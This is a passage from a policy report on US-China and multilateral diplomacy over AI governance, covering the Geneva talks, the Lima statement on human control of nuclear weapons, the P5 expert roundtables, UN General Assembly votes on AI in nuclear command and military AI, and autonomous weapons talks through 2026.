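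China sent the head of its North America department to Geneva, although its arms control department normally handles negotiations on AI governance. Geopolitechs concluded that Beijing saw the meeting as part of its relations with the United States, much as it had treated climate talks, while the Americans had sent technology specialists for a professional exchange. Many Chinese experts doubted that the United States could keep any promise about regulation, because Congress had passed no AI law and the next president could cancel Biden's executive order on AI, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

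Better preparation would have spared the two delegations some surprises, but it would not have given either of them more to offer. The Americans had no authority to trade away chip controls, and the Chinese had little reason to discuss the weaknesses of their own models without getting anything in return. But export controls cannot be the whole explanation, because they were still in force six months later, when Xi complained about them in Lima and agreed to the nuclear statement at the same meeting. The controls seem to have prevented detailed technical work between officials, but not a general promise by the two leaders that required little of either side.

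### Which topics might have worked

If the agenda was part of the problem, it would help to know which subjects the two countries already see similarly. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) searched policy documents for such subjects in their conference paper, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. The eight researchers, including Jeffrey Ding, a specialist on Chinese technology, conducted the study between April and June 2024, as officials prepared for and held the Geneva talks.

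The researchers collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that developers publish with new models. Most dated from 2023 or later. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country's institutions tell audiences at home. They read the documents in the original languages, picked out 430 passages and sorted them by type of risk and type of policy, using a scheme adapted from one at Georgetown University. Two of the researchers independently rated how far the countries agreed on each subject and discussed the cases where their ratings differed.

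| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
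| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on computing power and data; liability; trial schemes |

Agreement was strongest on subjects where neither government has much to lose, such as software reliability. It was weak on limits on computing power, which China had protested against in Geneva.

The most useful findings for security concern dangerous capabilities, which the two countries describe in similar words but test differently. Biden's order considered how much a model would add to what someone seeking chemical or biological weapons could already find on the internet. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals, but classified the subject as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to produce forbidden text and still be able to help a patient attacker solve the practical problems of making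 a weapon. In early 2024, a Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make such weapons, but a later draft omitted the reference.

Documents from both countries stressed the need to prevent theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore recommended that the governments discuss which dangerous abilities to test for and how to keep advanced models from non-state actors. They would leave product reliability to standards bodies and labelling AI-made content to companies. Unofficial talks could cover newer ideas, such as registering any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

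The sample weakens the whole comparison because, in places, it compares a former American administration with Chinese companies. About 85 per cent of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump had revoked before the paper appeared. Nearly half of the Chinese passages came from companies. The researchers did not formally measure how consistently they had sorted the passages, and they acknowledge that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable.

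Their categories also did not include AI in the command of nuclear forces, the one specific point on which the two presidents agreed that year, so this method could not have found it.

### What the presidents said in Lima

Biden and Xi met in Peru on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they endorsed the principle of "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner".

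The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) contains the same nuclear clause but does not mention other military uses of AI. The ministry added those a few hours later in a fuller account, *Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima*. The two governments published separate accounts and no joint text. The nuclear clause in these accounts does not name AI, but the surrounding sentences make clear that it refers to AI. Xinhua, the state news agency, named AI in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), which wrote of human control "instead of AI".

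It is unclear how much the Geneva meeting contributed to the presidents' agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. The American account describes the presidents as building on the earlier dialogue, but VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* says that the officials in Geneva are not believed to have discussed nuclear weapons. In May 2024 the State Department had publicly urged China to match the 2022 American commitment to human control. Reporters in Lima asked Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, whether China had changed its position. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he replied that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside, and left the reporters "to fill in the gaps".

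### What the words leave open

The clause covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, the last step in a long process. An AI system could still advise a leader on whether to strike and which targets to hit, and a leader with a few minutes to decide might simply approve its recommendation. Sun had warned that human control over weapons often becomes this kind of formality.

The clause does not cover early warning either. If software that sorts radar and satellite data falsely reported incoming missiles, a president might order a launch in response. This would still meet the statement's requirement that a human make the decision.

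The presidents also did not define "human control". A government could build a system that fires automatically under set conditions and argue that a person had made the decision when approving those conditions. Some later descriptions make the promise sound broader than it was. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a report for the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, says the presidents agreed not to give AI control of "nuclear weapons systems". That would include parts of those systems that the Lima wording does not cover.

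Neither government can check whether the other complies, because neither would let a rival inspect its nuclear command software. The presidents did not promise to exchange information about their systems or to hold a follow-up meeting on the subject.

### Old policy or a new step

Nover noted in *China says no to AI-powered nukes* that the statement repeated existing American policy, which a national security memorandum had set out the month before. Sullivan conceded that nobody had been about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. There is no public evidence that either country altered a system or cancelled a project because of the statement.

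Sullivan saw a different danger, that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He saw a simple principle as a place to start. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) made a similar case. It said the statement had eased fears that major powers might automate launch decisions, but it considered it more important that the two countries had shown they could agree on the subject at all.

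The statement meant more coming from Xi. China had resisted a public declaration on the subject, according to Nover, and the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) counts this as China's first. China's arsenal was also growing fast. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), an RSIS analysis from Singapore, cites estimates of 350 Chinese warheads in 2021 and about 500 in January 2024, against 3,708 for the United States. Because China says little about its nuclear forces, even a statement that was easy to make gives others a standard to hold it to.

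So the statement mattered mostly because China had agreed to it and because the two governments could build on it. Sullivan was careful not to predict further steps. None followed under Biden, and Sullivan said Trump's team had not assured him that it would carry the agreement forward.

### Whether Trump has reaffirmed it

In April 2025 Camp and Bachman found that the new administration had not said whether it would continue the AI talks. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, China raised AI as a field for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, CNAS urged him to reaffirm human control and have working-level experts discuss AI in nuclear operations. Trump said after the visit that he and Xi had discussed "denuclearization". Arms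 Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reported that Wang Yi's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their statement, published in full as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), says a nuclear war cannot be won and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but does not mention AI or human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

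This is the closest the administration has come to reaffirming the Lima statement, but it differs in two ways. It covers military decisions in general, whereas the firm part of the Lima statement covered only nuclear use, and it requires less, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (The News International, 2026) quotes Bessent as referring to "any military decisions that SI" makes, where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. Taken literally, this means that the AI makes the decision with some human involvement. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bessent also said such systems should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which leaves open how much they may do in minor ones.

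A Treasury secretary's remarks in a television interview carry less weight than the matching accounts both governments published after Lima. More than a week after the Shenzhen meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

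## AI in nuclear command: expert roundtables and government votes

Only the United States and China joined the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Experts from all five recognised nuclear powers had been discussing the same principle since late 2023, but their governments have never affirmed it together. The experts' dialogue is one of the few on AI security that Russians attend. When the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject in December 2025, Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against it and China abstained.

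### The Normandy roundtables

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which trains diplomats and military officers, convened the experts. They call the meetings the Normandy P5 Initiative, after a peace manifesto that Nobel laureates and other thinkers issued in 2019. The initiative began in 2021, and by the end of 2024 the experts had met four times in person, in Caen and Geneva, and several times online. The main funders were the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI.

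The early meetings dealt with nuclear risk in general. Strategic Foresight Group's notice of the March 2023 meeting, *P5 Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023), describes the series as track two. The convenors consulted officials beforehand, including the American diplomat Bruce Turner. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held a similar retreat in Montreux that year for 14 senior experts and former officials from the five states, according to its *Nuclear Risks* (2025).

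The roundtable of 11–13 December 2023 held a separate session on AI. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts' Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023), the experts worried that officers would trust AI too much, that an enemy would manipulate early-warning systems, and that several AI systems might work against each other. They recommended that the five governments jointly declare that a human would always remain "in the loop" of nuclear command, a declaration the UN Security Council could then endorse. They also wanted each government to run exercises to identify its own red lines on AI. The convenors thought the session went so well that they devoted all of 2024 to the subject.

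The experts were more pessimistic in the next discussion, held online on 24 June 2024. They thought any agreement to limit AI in nuclear systems would be hard to reach, and noted that the five governments had not even agreed on a general declaration on human responsibility. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), governments were cautious about even discussing the subject because they wanted to protect secrets and keep ahead of rivals, and because some thought the technology too immature to matter or denied that it posed any risk.

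The last roundtable took place in Geneva in early December 2024, less than three weeks after Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024), political leaders, military officials, strategic experts and AI specialists attended, which brought the meeting closer to track one-and-a-half. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders.) The participants discussed how to make the Lima agreement work. As with the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, the experts could build on what the governments had already done. Evidence that the experts influenced the governments is harder to find.

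The convenors wrote all the summaries and say that none is a consensus document. They record that the experts disagreed in December 2024, but not which country's experts held which view. It is therefore unclear whether the Russian experts, for example, supported the joint declaration that their government has not made.

### What the experts feared

The experts' main concern in June 2024 was that a leader warned of incoming missiles may have only minutes to decide whether to fire back. Some delivery systems already need so little human input that they shorten that time further. The Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), a policy brief that grew out of the roundtables, explains that AI could help or hurt. If software does in two minutes an analysis that would take a human team six, the leader gains four minutes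 to think. But if the rival's forces also speed up, that gain disappears, and both sides end up leaving more of the judgement to software.

The experts also worried about overconfidence in AI, because the aides who brief a leader may use it to compile the briefing. They cited research suggesting that younger people in particular trust AI readings too readily and lack the reasoning skills to challenge them. Training data are another weakness. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so a model meant to recognise the start of one has to learn from simulations and may behave unpredictably when real events look different.

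The experts also discussed the fear that AI could expose hidden nuclear forces. A nuclear power deters attack by keeping some weapons where an enemy cannot find them, on submarines or on lorries that move around the country. If AI became good enough at searching satellite images and other sensor data, an enemy might locate and destroy them all in a first strike. A government that merely believed this could happen would have reason to build more weapons, or to use the ones it had early in a crisis. Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group think the problem mainly concerns China, which relies on mobile launchers, and matters less to the other four because they depend more on submarines. This probably understates Russia's exposure, since Russia also keeps many missiles on mobile launchers.

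A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would not reduce this third danger. The rival's reconnaissance forces would use AI to find the launchers, and they could do so while humans remained in full control of both countries' weapons.

### Why two warnings are better than one

The experts' most practical recommendation was that commanders should check any AI warning of an attack against another source. The two convenors, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, report this differently. The Centre's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) includes among the experts' observations that neural networks, the technology behind chatbots and image recognition, should be kept out of military systems altogether. It reserves the second source for cases where commanders use older software that follows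 fixed rules. The Strategic Foresight Group recommends a second source for "probabilistic AI", a term that normally includes neural networks. Governments are far more likely to accept this version than a ban, because their armed forces already use neural networks to sort images.

Some simple arithmetic shows what a second source can do. The figures here are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose that a detector wrongly reports an attack on one day in 1,000. By itself it will raise a false alarm about every 2.7 years. Now add a second detector with the same error rate, and suppose that commanders act only when both report an attack on the same day. The chance of a false joint alarm is:

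chance that the first is wrong × chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong

If two detectors each give a false alarm one day in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day one day in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), or about once every 2,700 years. But if the second detector repeats a tenth of the first one's mistakes, this will happen one day in 10,000 (1/1,000 × 1/10), or about once every 27 years.

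| Warning system | Days with a false alarm | Average time between false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 years | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Two, with independent errors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | About 1 in 2 |
| Two; the second repeats a tenth of the first's errors | 1 in 10,000 | 27 years | About 1 in 100 |
| Two; the second repeats half of the first's errors | 1 in 2,000 | 5.5 years | About 1 in 500 |

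The last column assumes that a real attack comes on one day in a million and that both detectors always detect it. Attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm from the single detector is false, even though the detector is right on 99.9 per cent of days. An officer who knows only the 99.9 per cent figure will trust the alarm far too much.

Detectors that share a weakness can make the same mistake. Two models trained on the same simulated attacks may misread the same unusual event, and two models that use the same radar will both get bad data if the radar is faulty or an enemy feeds it false signals. The Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group suggest research into backup algorithms trained on different datasets, which would deal with the shared training data but not the shared radar. Adding a different kind of sensor would help more. In 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds set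 off a false alarm in a Soviet warning satellite, but it would not have affected a radar on the ground.

Requiring a second source to confirm an attack also makes it more likely that a real one will be missed. If each detector independently misses one real attack in 100, a system that needs both to agree will miss almost two in 100. The second report may also arrive too late. A government that fears losing its weapons in a first strike might therefore decide to act when either detector reports an attack, but it would then get about twice as many false alarms as with one detector. So a second source helps only if leaders have time to wait for it and are willing to do so.

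### Why transparency had to wait

The December 2024 roundtable focused on three principles. Humans should control all nuclear decisions, including the assessment of AI outputs. Operators should be able to understand how a system reached its output, a principle the experts called explainability. Any use of AI should also comply with the laws of war. The Strategic Foresight Group described a fourth principle, transparency between governments, as "ideal" but hard to put into practice, because the robust verification it would need did not look practical in the short term.

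No government will hand a rival the software that warns it of an attack, and even an honest description could help an enemy work out which false signals the system would accept as real. A rival would also have little reason to believe a reassuring description it couldn't check. In June 2024 the experts said that not knowing what others were doing was adding to tension, and that governments had little incentive to publish more while relations were so bad.

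The Geneva Centre's summary of the same roundtable nevertheless calls transparency "critical". The two accounts are easier to reconcile if they refer to different kinds of transparency. A government can publish its policy on where it will and won't use AI without revealing any code, and the experts wanted the five to do this in their nuclear doctrines. Others could then quote the policy back to the government, although they could not check whether it complies.

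Explainability is easier because each country can demand it of its own engineers without needing anything from a rival. It would make an accident less likely but would not prove this to the other side.

The experts suggested other steps that need little or no inspection, such as national safety audits and a channel for quick contact when an AI system malfunctions. They also proposed joint guidelines against systems that could launch a pre-emptive strike because an algorithm predicts an attack. In their brief, the Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group went further and proposed physically separating the launch command from the systems that provide warnings and advice, so that a fault in one could not reach the other. They also suggested eventually creating an intergovernmental agency for AI in nuclear command. Nothing in the public record suggests that the five governments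 have taken up either idea.

The brief calls the December 2024 meeting the "concluding roundtable", and neither convenor appears to have announced another. The roundtables seem to have ended just as the governments began to vote on AI in nuclear command.

### The official P5 process

The experts had hoped to pass the subject on to the official P5 process, in which the five governments have coordinated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 2009. The process produced the 2022 glossary of nuclear terms that encouraged the Brookings–Tsinghua teams. On 3 January 2022 the five leaders issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war. The process continued after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and officials held five working-level meetings on nuclear doctrine, risk reduction and related matters in the year to December 2023.

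AI was not on the agenda of the official process. In 2023 and again in 2024, the experts asked for it to be added. The second time, they suggested that a newly created experts' track within the process discuss AI and that AI terms be added to the glossary. In February 2025, the Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group reported that the process still did not cover AI.

Many of the experts in June 2024 thought that AI in nuclear command could not be discussed in isolation from cyber and space security, but that a joint declaration might be achievable if governments kept it separate from other disputes. Carnegie Endowment (2024) instead argued for new forums devoted to AI, modelled on a UN group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons. The forums could later pass their findings to the P5 process. Carnegie was concerned that addressing old nuclear disagreements and new AI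 risks in the same talks would make both harder to resolve. Governments would still have to agree to create the new forums.

### Resolution 80/23

States without nuclear weapons proposed a resolution without waiting for the five nuclear-weapon states. Mexico began consulting other governments on it in July 2025 and tabled it in October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the UN library's record of the draft (United Nations, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). Nuclear powers once tested weapons in Kazakhstan and Kiribati.

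In the final text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this and put it into effect, and to state that such systems will not independently start a decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments may voluntarily tell other states what they have done, as long as this does not harm their national security. Resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

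Mexico had tried to make the text easy to accept. Its delegate told the committee that the draft would cost nothing and create no new mechanism or process, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt supported the resolution but regretted how much of its ambition Mexico had given up during the consultations, and complained that the nuclear powers had refused to support it anyway.

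The Assembly's disarmament committee adopted the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No state with nuclear weapons voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine votes against as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

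| State | Vote | Reason | Earlier position on human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Text underplays the benefits of AI | Joint policy with France and the United Kingdom; Lima statement |
| United Kingdom | Against | Same joint explanation | Joint policy with France and the United States |
| France | Against | Same joint explanation | Joint policy with the United Kingdom and the United States |
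| Russia | Against | Premature before nuclear states have discussed it, as reported by Mennesson and Harjani | None cited in the resolution |
| China | Abstained | Reportedly similar to the others' | Lima statement |

Speaking for the three Western powers, France objected in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. It then repeated their commitment to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. This goes further than the Lima statement because "informing" extends human control to warnings and briefings. It is also close to what the Assembly demanded, and Mexico had quoted an almost identical passage in the preamble.

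The complaint about benefits was partly justified. The preamble welcomes AI as a tool for verifying disarmament but does not mention that it might reduce false alarms. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), another automatic transcript, Japan says it abstained because of the balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted for the resolution but also thought it could have included more about how AI might help prevent nuclear war. It abstained on a paragraph about hallucinations and other technical faults because it thought the wording might overstate the danger. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* shows that only 94 states supported that paragraph in committee and 47 abstained. But a government that merely wanted a better-balanced text could have abstained on the whole resolution,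 as Japan did, so the three Western powers must have had a stronger objection.

A dislike of UN rules on AI in general may partly explain the American vote. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation warning against "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The warning was about a separate resolution on military AI. Neither Britain nor France voted against that resolution, so the same dislike cannot explain their votes.

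Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that Russia considered it premature for the General Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. AI was not on the agenda of the official P5 process in early 2025, which weakens Russia's argument. The paper says only that China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers, so it is unclear whether China disliked the forum, the content or both. By abstaining, China avoided voting against a text that approvingly mentions its own statement in Lima. The United States voted against the text despite the same reference, but the US president who made that statement had left office.

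Pakistan abstained because it thought the resolution should have covered dangers outside command systems and differences in how nuclear states run those systems. India also abstained.

The Assembly also put the subject on the provisional agenda for its next session, in autumn 2026. Eight states voted against the paragraph that did this, and 44 abstained. Governments can propose a new resolution under an agenda item but do not have to, and it is unclear whether the Assembly voted on one that autumn.

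### The 2026 review conference

When the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty, early drafts of the final document included language on AI in nuclear command. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, says that Russia alone opposed this language and that the final draft omitted it. Rauf's article is a polemic against all five nuclear powers, but it is based on a comparison of successive drafts. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, do not mention the AI passage, but they report that two other paragraphs were dropped in the last round, apparently because Russia objected. Rauf's claim is therefore plausible, though it seems to rest on a single account.

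If Rauf is right, the United States, Britain and France were willing to accept some language on AI in this document six months after voting against General Assembly resolution 80/23. Each of them could veto wording at the treaty conference, which works by consensus, whereas in the General Assembly other states had enough votes to adopt the resolution without them.

The conference ended without an agreed document, as it had in 2015 and 2022, so the AI passage would have had no effect in any case. Flatoff and Kimball say a dispute between the United States and Iran over Iran's nuclear programme was a major reason for the failure to agree. They also report that the five nuclear powers, despite their disagreements, worked together to remove specific commitments that would have required them to do more on disarmament.

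### Why the five will not affirm it together

In June 2024 the experts thought a joint declaration "ought to be achievable", because the five had already made such statements individually or in smaller groups. But those statements differ in scope. The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the three Western powers' policy also covers the information that decision is based on. The preamble to resolution 80/23 cites declarations by the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom, but none by Russia. A joint text would need a single scope, and a government that had promised less would have to explain what it wanted to leave out.

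Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) draws on research by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network to compare American, Chinese and Russian writing on the subject. There is interest in all three countries in using AI for early warning, advising commanders and choosing targets, and some Russian sources also see a use for it in planning retaliation. These are fairly clearly the uses that governments might want to leave out of a promise on human control, and a promise covering only the final decision would not restrict them. If the promise covered the entire command system, others could ask how much control an officer really has over software that sorts thousands of signals a second. Russia might also face questions about Perimeter, a Soviet-era system meant to ensure that a launch order got through even if an attack had killed the country's leaders.

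Some governments may not yet know what they could promise. Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group say one obstacle to agreement is that each of the five countries is internally unclear about how AI might enter nuclear command. Officials who have not decided what to build will be reluctant to rule anything out. A government can later interpret its own statement as it likes, but it would have less freedom with a joint statement, because the four other signatories could accuse it of breaking the agreement.

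China may also fear that a five-power declaration on AI would lead to five-power negotiations on its growing arsenal. At the 2026 conference the United States promoted its proposal for multilateral talks on arms control and strategic stability. On 29 April Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese arms control official who had co-chaired the AI dialogue with Britain, said that China had "no interest" in such talks, because they would shift responsibility away from the country with the largest arsenal. (Sun meant the United States, though by most estimates Russia has more warheads.) Three weeks later Britain and France joined the United States in urging all five powers to take part. The Lima statement carried less risk of leading to such negotiations, because it was bilateral and did not provide for further meetings on the subject.

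A joint declaration is still possible. The five leaders agreed on one about nuclear war in January 2022, when their relations were already poor, by keeping it short and general. The Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group suggest doing the same for AI, with the leaders issuing a brief statement first and officials working out the details later. Trump, Xi and Putin took a similar approach in Shenzhen in November 2026, but their declaration left out AI, and the British and French leaders did not join it.

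## Declarations and United Nations votes on military AI

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on AI in nuclear command and also voted on two broader texts. One covered military AI in general, and the other covered autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The United States and Russia opposed both texts, and Britain supported both. China supported the military AI text and abstained on the autonomous weapons text.

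China and Russia never cast the same vote on these two subjects or on nuclear command in 2024 or 2025, so the votes did not split between a Western camp and a Chinese and Russian one. The United States and Russia voted together on all three texts in December 2025, though often for quite different reasons.

### The resolution on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea first proposed a resolution on military AI in 2024. It named several risks, including an arms race, miscalculation and the spread of the technology to non-state actors, and encouraged governments to address them. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against it, while the United States, under President Biden,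 voted in favour.

The sponsors proposed a similar text in 2025, and this time the United States voted against it. The full Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The other opponents were Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Britain and China almost certainly voted in favour, since neither is on the United Nations' full list of states that opposed the text or abstained. Neither is on Reaching Critical Will's list of governments that explained their votes in committee. China's support fits its general preference for UN forums, and Britain's fits its practice of backing texts written by close allies.

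The main new element in 2025 was a plan for three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The secretariat put the extra cost at about $77,600, mostly for interpreters and documents. The American delegate nevertheless saw the plan as the start of "a global governance regime". In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, the delegate says that the Trump administration will reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", and that settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The delegate also says that the American military was the first to publish a policy on autonomy in weapons, and that the United States is happy to discuss the subject with other countries outside the UN.

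The three days of talks could not impose any controls themselves, but the United States objected because it feared they might lead to rules. The Dutch delegate had said that the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint", which left that possibility open.

Russia's delegate said the text promoted an exclusively Western approach based on "responsible use" and gave standing to meetings that not everyone could attend, especially the summits on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had started. The delegate argued that tests such as "human-centred" and "trustworthy" do not appear in the laws of war and that states have never agreed on what they mean. Russia also thought the text exaggerated the dangers, since AI in weapons could reduce errors and miscalculation. It objected to a role for companies and campaign groups, and suggested that the UN Disarmament Commission could hold the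 same discussion at no extra cost. The commission works by consensus, so Russia could block any conclusion it disliked.

Before voting on the whole text, the committee voted separately on 14 of its paragraphs, and the counts show that the American and Russian objections overlapped little. Two states voted against the preamble's paragraph on responsible use. Russia and Iran had both said they would, so the United States probably did not. One state voted against each of the two paragraphs on human rights law. Russia had said it would abstain on these, and the American delegate had rejected any reference to human rights law, so that vote was probably American. The United States seems to have objected mainly to the UN taking up the subject, rather than to the idea of responsible use, which it had promoted itself.

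Governments that voted the other way shared some of Russia's criticism. Mexico backed the resolution but complained that the sponsors kept using the phrase "responsible use" before states had agreed on its meaning. It also noted that the discussion was unequal between countries that already use military AI and those that do not, and objected to treating talks among small groups of like-minded states as inclusive. Mexico and Egypt wanted stronger language on human control, which Russia did not want. But Russia's complaint about who writes the definitions is fair, and China has made it too.

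The same morning, the committee endorsed without a vote a permanent UN body on the security of information technology. It succeeds the open-ended working group that Russia had proposed after cyber talks failed in 2017. The secretariat estimated that the new body would cost almost $1 million in 2026, more than twelve times as much as the talks on military AI. The American delegate complained about references to gender and development but was "pleased to join consensus".

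Hostility to the UN therefore cannot fully explain the American vote on military AI. The cyber body decides by consensus, so the United States can block anything it dislikes. The body also came out of years of negotiation in which American officials helped shape its terms. And in cyberspace the United States was not trying to protect a lead in a new technology from rules that might slow it down.

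### Autonomous weapons

Russia has opposed the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons from the beginning, and the United Nations record of the first committee vote, in 2023, includes its explanation. In 2024 only Belarus and North Korea joined it in voting against. China abstained, as did several countries that fear Russia, including Poland, the three Baltic states and Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). Ukraine depends on drones to hold off a larger army, which gives it a reason to hesitate over limits on them. Britain and the United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

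In 2025 the United States switched to voting against the resolution on military AI as well, while Britain, China and Russia did not change their votes. The transcript and Reaching Critical Will both record 163 committee votes in favour of the 2025 text, while the Arms Control Association gives 166.

| Vote | For–against–abstained | United States | Russia | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
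| Military AI, committee, 2024 | 165–2–6 | For | Against | For | For |
| Military AI, committee, 2025 | 163–5–5 | Against | Against | For | For |
| Military AI, plenary, 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | Against | For | For |
| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2024 | 161–3–13 | For | Against | Abstained | For |
| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2025 | 156–5–8 | Against | Against | Abstained | For |
| Autonomous weapons, plenary, 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Against | Abstained | For |

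Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives a figure for autumn 2026 that appears to come from that year's committee vote. If so, support in committee rose by seven. It is unclear whether any of the four countries changed its vote on this resolution or on military AI.

China's abstentions are consistent with its earlier policy. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. It can therefore claim to favour a ban without accepting whatever definition a majority of states might adopt.

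The General Assembly cannot make binding rules on weapons. Its 2025 resolution asked the members of a separate treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to finish drafting the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons, with a view to later negotiations. The convention's members last banned a weapon, blinding lasers, in 1995. They decide by consensus, which is why sceptical governments prefer this forum. They made some progress in September 2026, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

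The convention's members then met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in a video message, urged delegates from more than 120 states to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the delegates agreed to work on rules by 2028, but that the Russian delegation's opposition weakened the text. CNA's version, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), also attributes the weakening to the United States and reports that the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding.

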